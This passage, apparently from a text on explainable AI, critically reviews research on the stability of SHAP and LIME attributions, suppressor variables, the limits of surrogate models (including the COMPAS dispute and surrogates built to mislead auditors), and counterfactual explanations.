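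*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) found larger differences between types of model. The researchers used data on 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies to predict whether each went by air or by land or sea. They trained six models and explained each under 20 random seeds. Each seed changed both the split between training and test data and the random choices in training, so the results combine the two effects. The cases that SHAP explained also changed.

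The overlap between two lists of the five most important features is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists that share four features score 0.67, and lists that share two score 0.25. Gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, had an average overlap of 0.80 between versions trained with different random seeds. A random forest, which averages separately grown trees, had 0.76. One of the neural networks had only 0.38, so two versions of it typically shared two or three of their top five features.

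Across the full rankings of all 47 features, by contrast, logistic regression was the most stable model, with an average correlation of 0.92 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree models. Many features had scores close to zero in the tree models, and their order changed freely between seeds. A doctor or a shipping manager would not care about those changes, so overlap among the top features is more useful to them.

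Different types of model agreed less. After averaging over seeds, their top-five lists had a mean overlap of 0.44, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 1. Logistic regression and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on destination country and product type. The tree models and the largest network relied more on quantity, price and weight.

Balfaqih and Arief attribute this disagreement to the Rashomon effect, but the six models were only roughly equal in accuracy, ranging from 83.3 to 86.8 per cent. The random forest was significantly better than every linear or neural model. With a small *ε*, several of the six would not belong to the Rashomon set, so part of the disagreement is between better and worse models.

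The features that SHAP ranked highest did matter to each model. Replacing the top five with their average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The lists are therefore unlikely to have differed only because SHAP was unreliable, but the test replaced all five features together, so it cannot confirm their order.

### Explaining the same model twice

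Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated variation in the model from variation in the explanation. They used two small datasets, of 392 and 988 cases, and two large ones of about 45,000. They changed the model's seed in one set of runs, keeping the explanation settings fixed. In the other set, they kept the model fixed and drew a new set of 100 reference cases for each run.

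Changing the model's seed generally altered the explanation more than changing the reference cases did on the small datasets, and less on the large ones. This is consistent with the idea that a small sample allows more models to be equally accurate, but the experiment probably understates the problem, because the small-data models all learned from the same cases. The researchers also could not perfectly isolate the effect of the reference cases, because they could not fully control how SHAP samples groups of features.

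In one example, two runs of SHAP on the same model gave different main reasons for refusing the same applicant a loan. One run listed the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The other listed savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

That applicant was an extreme case. On the same dataset and with the same type of neural network, the leading feature stayed the same about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. On one of the large credit datasets, however, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43 per cent of comparisons. The scores changed little, but several features had nearly equal scores, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. Explanations were not reliably stable even for confident predictions.

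Using more reference cases reduces this variation. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and rankings became more stable as the reference set grew. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. In the two-feature hospital model with age and lactate, suppose the reference patients all have normal lactate and are drawn from a group in which half are over 65. The older patient's age score will average 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for ten reference patients, 0.01 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000.

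A stable explanation may not answer the question the user had in mind. Hwang and colleagues also condensed the training data into 100 typical cases, which made repeated runs much more alike. They then compared the resulting explanations with ones that used all the training data. On the large credit dataset just mentioned, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold for disagreement in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, because condensing the data had changed the comparison that SHAP was making.

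Other experiments have found SHAP much more stable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explained 50 cases from each of four datasets and repeated every explanation 50 times on a fixed model. On two datasets, the SHAP scores were practically identical in every run. On the other two, the scores of the less important features were harder to separate. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. These results are compatible with those of Hwang and colleagues, who deliberately changed the reference cases between runs and so introduced a major source of variation.

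An explanation can also depend on which cases are explained. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on each of seven datasets and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, using the features with the highest SHAP scores. They then refitted the surrogate on 50 resamples of the explained cases. Its weights changed by an average of 1 to 13 per cent on six datasets, but by 65 per cent on California house prices. The researchers kept the features the same throughout, so the test does not show whether the SHAP ranking would also change.

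Kim and colleagues varied the cases they explained after training, while Poiret and colleagues varied the cases the model learned from. The hospital could resample the patients whose predictions it explains to see whether its summary of the model depends on which patients are included. This would not show whether training on a different 300 patients would have produced a model that uses the same features.

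### The claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this instability is mathematically unavoidable. Their paper is a preprint, and all three are independent researchers. They define three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- It is **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
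- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first a higher score and another gives the second a higher score. A complete ranking must put either lactate or base deficit ahead of the other. Suppose it puts lactate first. If the ranking is stable, it must do so for every model, including the one that gives base deficit the higher score, so it is not faithful to that model. The same contradiction follows if the ranking puts base deficit first.

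The proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Lean cannot check whether the assumption holds for real models. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, because if two models order the features differently, no single ranking without ties can match both.

The assumption also does not require the two models to be accurate, so a useless model that reverses the order would satisfy it. Caraker and colleagues address this by considering features that are interchangeable as predictors. If exchanging lactate and base deficit throughout the data would not change how well a model could predict, then swapping their roles in model A produces model B, which has exactly the same error. The theorem therefore applies to the example at the start of this section.

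Correlated features are often not interchangeable. If lactate's true weight is 0.6 and base deficit's is 0.4, swapping the weights raises the average error by 0.008. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. A tolerance of 0.02 would keep both versions in the set, so no complete ranking of the features could match every model in it. But a hospital that fits a model to data from 3,000 patients would almost never get the wrong order, so its ranking would be stable enough to use even though some models in the set rank the features differently.

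Caraker and colleagues sometimes overstate this result. They say that ranking a correlated pair amounts to tossing a coin, and give the example of a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio each rank first in about half of the retrained versions. A 50 per cent chance is right for two interchangeable features, but income and debt-to-income ratio can be correlated without being equally good predictors of default.

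The size of the problem also depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, the tree that first uses one of two correlated features leaves less for the other to explain. The paper's simplest theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature will score about 5.3 times as high as the other. In simulations, it was used only about twice as often in trees with a single split, and 1.3 times as often in trees three levels deep. In a random forest, the scores of interchangeable features should become nearly equal as more trees are added. Their order could still change, but a reader could see from the scores that they were nearly tied. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, so near-ties and reversals may be common.

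Completeness is the most sensible property to give up. If two features are interchangeable, a tie is the correct answer, and averaging scores over retrained models can reveal it. The data may also support a firm conclusion about the combined effect of correlated features even when they can't show which feature ranks higher. In the regression on 300 patients, the difference between the weights of lactate and base deficit had a standard deviation of 0.26, but their sum had one of only 0.06. The hospital could say with some confidence how strongly acid in the blood predicts severe illness, but not which of the two measurements matters more.

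## Why attribution methods credit features unrelated to the outcome

Weekend admission was a false positive because the hospital's model had learned a coincidence, and a better model would not have used it. But a feature can be unrelated to the outcome and still belong in the best possible model. Most attribution methods give such a feature a score, and readers can easily mistake that score for evidence of a link with the outcome.

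### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also tends to rise with age, so a reading that suggests disease in a patient of 30 may be ordinary in a patient of 75. A model that knows the patient's age can subtract the part of the reading that comes from age and judge what is left. Age improves the prediction, although nobody could guess who has the disease from age alone. It is therefore a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues, who give a similar example, reduce the problem to one equation:

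$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the recorded features, and *X*₂ is independent of *Y*. The best model is *X*₁ + *X*₂, which always equals *Y*.

Suppose all three variables have a mean of zero, and in one case *Y* is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, so *X*₁ is −2. In marginal SHAP, the version tied to the model, each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so *X*₁ scores −2 and *X*₂ scores +3. The scores correctly add up to the prediction of 1. Only *X*₁ is related to the outcome, but a reader would conclude from the scores that *X*₂ was the main reason for the high prediction and that *X*₁ counted against it.

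Conditional SHAP, the version tied to the data, can do even worse. If *Y* and *X*₂ follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best guess of *Y* is −1 for someone who knows only that *X*₁ is −2, and 0 for someone who knows only *X*₂. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1-(-1)\bigr) = 1$$

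The irrelevant feature receives all the credit.

Suppose that in a different dataset *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent and *Y* is their sum. The best model is again *X*₁ + *X*₂, and a case with the values −2 and 3 again gets marginal SHAP scores of −2 and +3. Here, though, both features are related to the outcome. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine separate evidence in another. A method that uses only the model and the case must produce the same scores for both datasets, so it cannot be used to identify which features are related to the outcome.

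### The weight on an irrelevant feature

Real features rarely cancel noise perfectly. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, *Y* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first feature is *Y* plus noise, and the second is noise alone:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

The two noise terms are normally distributed with variances *s*₁² and *s*₂² and a correlation of *c*. Because they are correlated, *X*₂ carries information about the noise in *X*₁. The best estimate of *H*₁ from *X*₂ is their covariance, *cs*₁*s*₂, divided by the variance of *X*₂, which gives (*cs*₁/*s*₂)*X*₂. The best classifier subtracts this estimate from *X*₁ and checks whether the result is positive or negative:

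$$X_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}X_2$$

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no decision. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, scale them so that their squares add up to 1:

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, *cs*₁/*s*₂ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01. The relevant feature therefore gets a weight of 0.70 and the irrelevant feature gets −0.71.

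The model can predict the outcome more accurately by using *X*₂ together with *X*₁. The best rule based on *X*₁ alone is right in 87 per cent of cases, and the best rule based on both features is right in 97 per cent. A rule based on *X*₂ alone would do no better than chance.

Comparing the weights exaggerates the problem somewhat, because *X*₂ varies less than *X*₁. Over many cases, the marginal SHAP scores have a standard deviation of 0.94 for *X*₁ and 0.50 for *X*₂, so *X*₂, the irrelevant feature, gets roughly half as much credit as *X*₁. Wilming and colleagues also describe data in which the irrelevant feature's weight is more than twice the relevant feature's.

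They derived formulas for the scores that many other methods would give. The table applies some of them to the same numbers:

| Method | What it measures | Score of *X*₁ | Score of *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit change in the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled between cases | 1.91 | 0.51 |

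Pixel flipping and permutation importance at least rank the relevant feature first. But pixel flipping is also a common test of whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation that credits *X*₂ would pass this test because removing *X*₂ makes the model worse, so such a test cannot detect that a credited feature is unrelated to the outcome.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the complaint into a formal requirement. An attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome:

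$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here *e*ⱼ is the score of feature *j*, and the crossed-out symbol means that the feature and the outcome are not independent. The requirement is minimal, since a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it.

Many popular methods fail, including the three in the table, both versions of SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also fail. The first adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and the second passes a prediction back through a neural network layer by layer. A simpler model would not solve the problem, because the models in both examples are already linear.

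Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero in the second example. The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. *X*₂ has no covariance with the output, because the model subtracts the part of *X*₁ that *X*₂ can predict. Wilming and colleagues think such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data.

The property also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose each of two genes is present in half the population, independently of the other, and a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of them. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method that credited both genes would violate the property, even though it would have found the kind of interaction that Haufe and colleagues mention as a goal of scientific discovery. Loosening the property to require an association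 only when the other features are known would not help, because suppressors also have that kind of association. The property is a reasonable check on claims about single features, but it cannot be a general definition of importance.

### Why more data do not remove the error

Wilming and colleagues analysed the best possible classifier using the true distribution of the data. With more cases, a fitted model's weight on *X*₂ would settle closer to −0.71 and its attribution would become more stable, but neither more data nor averaging over retrained models would reduce the score to zero.

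With limited data, a feature can also act as a suppressor by chance. In a sample of 50 patients, a feature unrelated to anything will still have some correlation with the noise in *X*₁. A fitted model will use it to cancel part of that noise in those patients, so the feature will receive an attribution for a role it does not have in the wider population. This part of the error shrinks as the sample grows.

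Small samples also make it hard to identify suppressors by testing whether credited features are correlated with the outcome. With the imagined hospital's 300 patients, a real but weak predictor, whose true correlation with the outcome is 0.1, would fail a 5 per cent significance test nearly six times in ten, so the hospital could easily dismiss it as a suppressor.

### Images with known answers

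*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested attribution methods on harder problems, using images in which the pixels related to the label were known. Each dataset had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images contained T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. In the simplest problem, a model had to identify which shape was present at a fixed position. In another, the shapes moved and rotated. In a third, both shapes appeared in every image, and the label depended on whether they were both lighter or both darker than the background, or one was lighter and the other darker.

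The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape carries information about the noise underneath the shape and can act as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to three types of model, using test images that the models had classified correctly. They compared these methods with four baselines that ignored the model, including random numbers and two edge-detection filters.

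No method was best in every test, and most explanations were less accurate on smoothed noise than on independent noise. When the shapes moved on a smoothed background, one of the edge filters outperformed nearly every attribution method. Poor models and a shortage of training data cannot explain this result, because the two neural networks for that problem were each trained on 36,000 images and were 99.5 and 100 per cent accurate.

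The edge filter did have an advantage, because the shapes stood out clearly in this problem. The comparison between backgrounds is also flawed, because the shapes were not equally visible. Clark and colleagues adjusted their visibility so that the models could learn each problem, and the moving shapes made up 57.5 per cent of the mixture on independent noise but only 37.5 per cent on smoothed noise. The fainter shapes could account for some of the decline.

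Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) removed this difference in a later experiment, reported in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They kept the shapes equally visible while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise, using 8 by 8 pixel images and the problem with two shapes. Every existing method they tested became less accurate as the share of smoothed noise rose, which is better evidence that correlated backgrounds cause false-positive attributions.

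Their own method, PatternLocal, remained stable. It begins with a linear surrogate for one prediction, such as the one LIME fits. It then takes real training cases similar to the case in question and measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among them:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

Here *ỹ* is the surrogate's output and *λ* is a setting that shrinks unstable scores. Cases that resemble the one being explained count for more. A suppressor can have a large weight in the surrogate and still get a score near zero, because its covariance with the output is small.

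On the larger Tetris-like images, PatternLocal explained a standard neural network clearly better than the other methods did when both shapes were present or when the shapes moved. The exception was moving shapes on smoothed noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters.

Gjølbye and colleagues also ran tests on brain scans with artificial lesions added, where a network had to tell rounded lesions from irregular ones. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to lie on the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels, and how much of it lay outside them. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only regions that scored above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

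| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. Over all regions, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. Its top regions were closest to the lesions, but most of their importance still lay outside them. Integrated gradients placed less importance outside the lesions on average, though its results varied greatly from scan to scan.

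Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on images for which they knew the correct answer, but a hospital has no such answers for its patients. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases similar to the patient. With only 30 such cases, an irrelevant feature's correlation with the surrogate's output would typically be off by about 0.19 by chance, so the correction for suppressors would introduce chance patterns of its own.

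### Exact Shapley scores can misrank features

Shapley scores can mislead even when there are no suppressors and the features are independent. For example, suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will spend in intensive care. It predicts one day for planned-surgery patients of any age, no days for emergency patients under 65, and four days for emergency patients over 65. All four combinations of age and admission type are equally common, so the average prediction is 1.5 days.

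Consider a patient under 65 who has planned surgery. The surgery alone settles the prediction of one day, and changing the patient's age would make no difference. The Shapley calculation considers two orders:

- If surgery arrives first, the expected stay falls from 1.5 days to 1, and age then changes nothing.
- If age arrives first, the expected stay falls from 1.5 days to 0.5, and surgery then raises it to 1.

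Surgery contributes −0.5 in one order and +0.5 in the other, so its score is 0. Age contributes 0 and −1, so its score is −0.5. Age therefore gets all the credit, even though surgery alone determines the prediction. These scores are exact, so a larger sample or a more precise calculation would not change them. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

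The scores describe how this patient's prediction came to differ from the average prediction, and the average includes emergency patients, for whom age matters a great deal. That could justify giving age some credit, but a doctor who asks why this patient was given one day would want to know about the surgery.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to a change in a feature. The result holds if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is with neural networks. It covers methods whose scores add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each.

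Suppose a model predicts risk from lactate alone, and a patient's predicted risk is 0.60 when the average is 0.10. Lactate's attribution score must be 0.50, because it has to account for the whole gap. But the risk curve could be rising or falling at the patient's lactate level, so the score doesn't indicate whether slightly less lactate would lower the prediction. The theorems concern what can happen in a broad class of models, so an attribution may still be informative for a particular model, especially a simple one. But changing the input and running the model again is a safer way to find out how a small change in a feature would affect the prediction.

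### True to the model or true to the world

The main reply to the suppressor examples is that an attribution describes the model, not the world. The best model in the first example adds *X*₂ to *X*₁, so a score of zero for *X*₂ would misdescribe it. A developer who dropped the feature because of that score would make the model worse. In the second example, accuracy would fall from 97 to 87 per cent. On this view, the method is working correctly, and the reader is wrong to assume that a feature important to the model must be linked to the outcome.

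In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the outcome. They put the suppressor in the first group, and object when people use attributions as evidence that a feature belongs in the second. The same caution applies to the XAI-TRIS scores, which count importance on background pixels as an error even if the model used those pixels. The scores can therefore show that an explanation highlighted pixels unrelated to the outcome, but not that it misdescribed the model.

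The reply works well for some engineering tasks. Developers can use attributions to find inputs that the model does not need, or inputs where an error would matter. If a clerk typed 30 instead of 3 for *X*₂ in the first example, the prediction would jump from 1 to 28. The hospital would want to check such a feature carefully, even if it is unrelated to the disease.

Even a claim about the model can be ambiguous. The formula *X*₁ + *X*₂ depends on *X*₂, but across real cases the output is independent of *X*₂ because the model has removed its influence. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". The output changes if *X*₂ changes alone, but not if *X*₁ changes with it as it does in real cases.

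Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to subtract that difference. An auditor checking for discrimination might see a high score for sex, suspect bias and demand that sex be removed from the model. But removing it would cause more false alarms for whichever sex had the higher normal level. The score correctly shows that sex affects the calculation, but to decide whether the effect is unfair, the auditor would have to compare the model's errors for men and women.

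Experts also need more than a description of the model to review its predictions. The doctor in LIME's flu example is supposed to judge a prediction by whether the listed symptoms make medical sense. A suppressor often won't make sense to an expert, who may then reject a good model. A doctor who accepts the explanation may learn a false link between the feature and the disease. Researchers looking for disease genes face the same risk, since a gene may score highly only because it helps the model correct another measurement.

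The reply is least useful for deciding what to change. Suppose someone wants to raise the prediction in the first example by increasing *X*₂ from 3 to 5. Editing only that entry in the record raises the prediction from 1 to 3. Changing *X*₂ in reality also lowers *X*₁ from −2 to −4, so the prediction stays at 1. The outcome stays at 1 in both cases. A patient or borrower who acted on the explanation could therefore make a real change without affecting the outcome or even the prediction.

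## How simple stand-in models misdescribe complex ones

A suppressor's score can describe a model correctly and still mislead anyone who reads it as a fact about patients. Surrogates, simple models fitted to imitate complex ones, add another source of error because a surrogate can match a complex model's outputs but compute them differently.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. It works in five steps:

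1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can understand, such as the words in a document or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off components at random.
3. Run the complex model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Choose a few components and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

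LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the complex model, *g* is the surrogate, *z* is an altered copy of case *x*, and *z′* records which components the copy still has. *D* is the distance between the copy and the case, and *σ* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω rules out any surrogate with more than *K* components. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first selects *K* components with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits those components by least squares.

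The cut-down hospital model shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose that switching off a feature replaces it with the reference patient's value, as in the Shapley calculation. The older patient's risk is then again 0.60 with both features, 0.20 with age alone, 0.30 with lactate alone and 0.10 with neither. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives age 0.20 and lactate 0.30, which are also their Shapley scores. If only *σ* is changed, so that each change to the patient cuts a copy's weight by a factor of ten, the fit gives age 0.28 and lactate 0.38.

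The second surrogate also predicts a risk of about −0.07 for the reference patient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear surrogate can predict any number, even when the model's outputs are probabilities. Developers can fit the surrogate to log-odds or keep its output between 0 and 1, but then its coefficients no longer translate directly into changes in predicted risk.

The other steps can distort the result too. With *K* set to 1, age would disappear from the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches could explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every patch. They also warn that if the model is strongly curved even near the case, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random choice of copies makes the explanation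 uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little. But if *σ* is very small, only a few copies carry much weight, and the fit is less stable.

With limited data, the altered copies may be the biggest problem, because LIME switches off features without regard to their correlations. For example, the standardized lactate and base deficit measurements have a correlation of 0.9. For a patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both, one copy keeps the high lactate but resets base deficit to the average. If the measurements are normally distributed, real patients with that lactate level have an average base deficit of 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the copy is about four standard deviations from what is typical. The hospital's 300 patients almost certainly include nobody like it, so no data constrain the risk the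 model predicts for it.

Distance weighting does not reliably remove such copies, because a copy that differs from the patient in only one feature can count as close even if no real patient could have that combination of features. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which surrogates fitted to generated cases pointed in the wrong direction in some regions, even on a trivial problem.

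### What an average fidelity score hides

Developers often judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the model it stands in for. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, 180 because of high debt and 20 because they moved house in the past year. A surrogate that simply refuses anyone with high debt agrees with the model on 980 applicants, so its fidelity is 98 per cent. A rule that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 80 per cent. The debt rule's fidelity is 90 per cent among all refused applicants and zero among refused applicants with low debt, because it explains none of the 20 refusals for a recent move.

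A small test could miss the problem. If the lender checked the rule on 50 random applicants, there would be a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none had both low debt and a recent move, in which case the rule would appear perfect. Fidelity also depends on who applies. If the model refused 180 of the next 1,000 applicants for high debt and another 100 for a recent move, fidelity would fall to 90 per cent, although neither the model nor the rule had changed.

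In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a stand-in model can never be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If a stand-in agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, she argues, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot know whether to trust a given explanation or the original model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read directly.

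The argument is strongest when people read the surrogate as a summary of the whole model. For a single decision, the lender can compare the rule's output with the model's. In each of the 20 cases, the rule approves an applicant whom the model refused, so the lender knows the explanation has failed and can withhold it. But this check can't detect a surrogate that gives the same output as the model for a different reason. Rudin considers that problem more important, and her main example is a dispute about race in criminal sentencing and bail.

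### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a logistic regression on data from 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to see which characteristics predicted a medium or high score. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, the journalists found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive such a score.

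Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objects to using it as evidence that COMPAS depends on race. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore match the scores quite accurately with a rule about race, even if COMPAS never used race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. According to its documentation, the score falls in a straight line as age rises. People with no earlier arrests should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the lowest scores at each age should also form a straight line, but they formed a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

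A regression that assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score would underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. If more of the youngest were black, the regression could compensate by giving weight to race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's analysis assumed a straight line, but its published regression put defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These bands allow for a crude curve. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the score falls by about 0.7 points between 26 and 44, roughly half the total fall between 20 and 60, and ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. Rudin and colleagues' objection is therefore still partly valid, but weaker than they claim.

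Missing data are a bigger problem for the regression. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, and the public data include none of the 22 items about work, education and drug use. If the answers to those questions differ by race, the regression will attribute their effect to race. Rudin and colleagues admit they cannot verify their own account either, because only the designers of COMPAS know the formula.

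The regression is good evidence that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories, but it cannot establish that COMPAS uses race as an input. COMPAS could be unfair even if it doesn't, because some of its questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, seem to be proxies for poverty.

ProPublica's best-known finding came from counting outcomes, not from a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin's objection to the regression therefore does not affect these false-alarm rates. Rudin and colleagues respond to them separately, by showing that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by the same measure.

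### Perfect agreement for the wrong reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can match a model's predictions on every case and still misdescribe the model. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the data. The model predicts "yes" when *x*₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate predicts "yes" when *x*₁ is at least 0. Their predictions always match, but if *x*₂ is race and *x*₁ is a feature the law allows, the surrogate hides the model's use of race from an auditor. Rudin's claim that no surrogate can be perfect therefore holds for how a model computes its output, but not for agreement on real cases.

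To test whether such surrogates fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. The students most often said to exclude race and gender and to include prior jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored prior jail time and missed court dates, and fitted three surrogates to it. They showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one surrogate, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

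| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with both pairs | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither pair | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the wanted pair | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer moves a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is still too large to put down to chance. Fidelity does not explain the gap, since students put little trust in the surrogate with the highest fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the last surrogate to mislead, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary methods produce misleading surrogates by accident. But a method that chooses surrogates only for fidelity and simplicity does not check whether they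 use the same features as the model.

A surrogate that matches the model on familiar data can also fail on new data. Suppose the hospital's model flags patients with above-average base deficit, and its surrogate flags those with above-average lactate. If the two measurements rose and fell together in every patient, the surrogate would have perfect fidelity. For normally distributed measurements with a correlation of *ρ*, the expected agreement is

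$$\tfrac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The surrogate agrees with the model 86 per cent of the time when the correlation between the measurements is 0.9, 67 per cent when it is 0.5, and only half the time when they are unrelated. A hospital that tested the surrogate on its own patients would not discover this drop in agreement, because its test patients would have the same correlation as its training patients. The surrogate could then fail at a second hospital with a weaker correlation, where doctors most needed to understand what the model was doing.

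### Counterfactuals without real cases behind them

Counterfactual explanations do not need a surrogate, but the search for a counterfactual also moves into regions with little or no data. Suppose a lender's model has learned from few borrowers and happens to approve people with monthly incomes between $2,400 and $2,450, although no borrower in that range ever repaid a loan. An applicant with an income of $2,350 might learn that another $50 would have meant approval. This is true of the model, but only because of an accident of training that could disappear when the lender retrains it.

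Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model's prediction stays the same along the whole path. In the lender example, any path from the applicant's $2,400 to a real borrower who repaid passes through cases the model refuses, so the counterfactual is unjustified.

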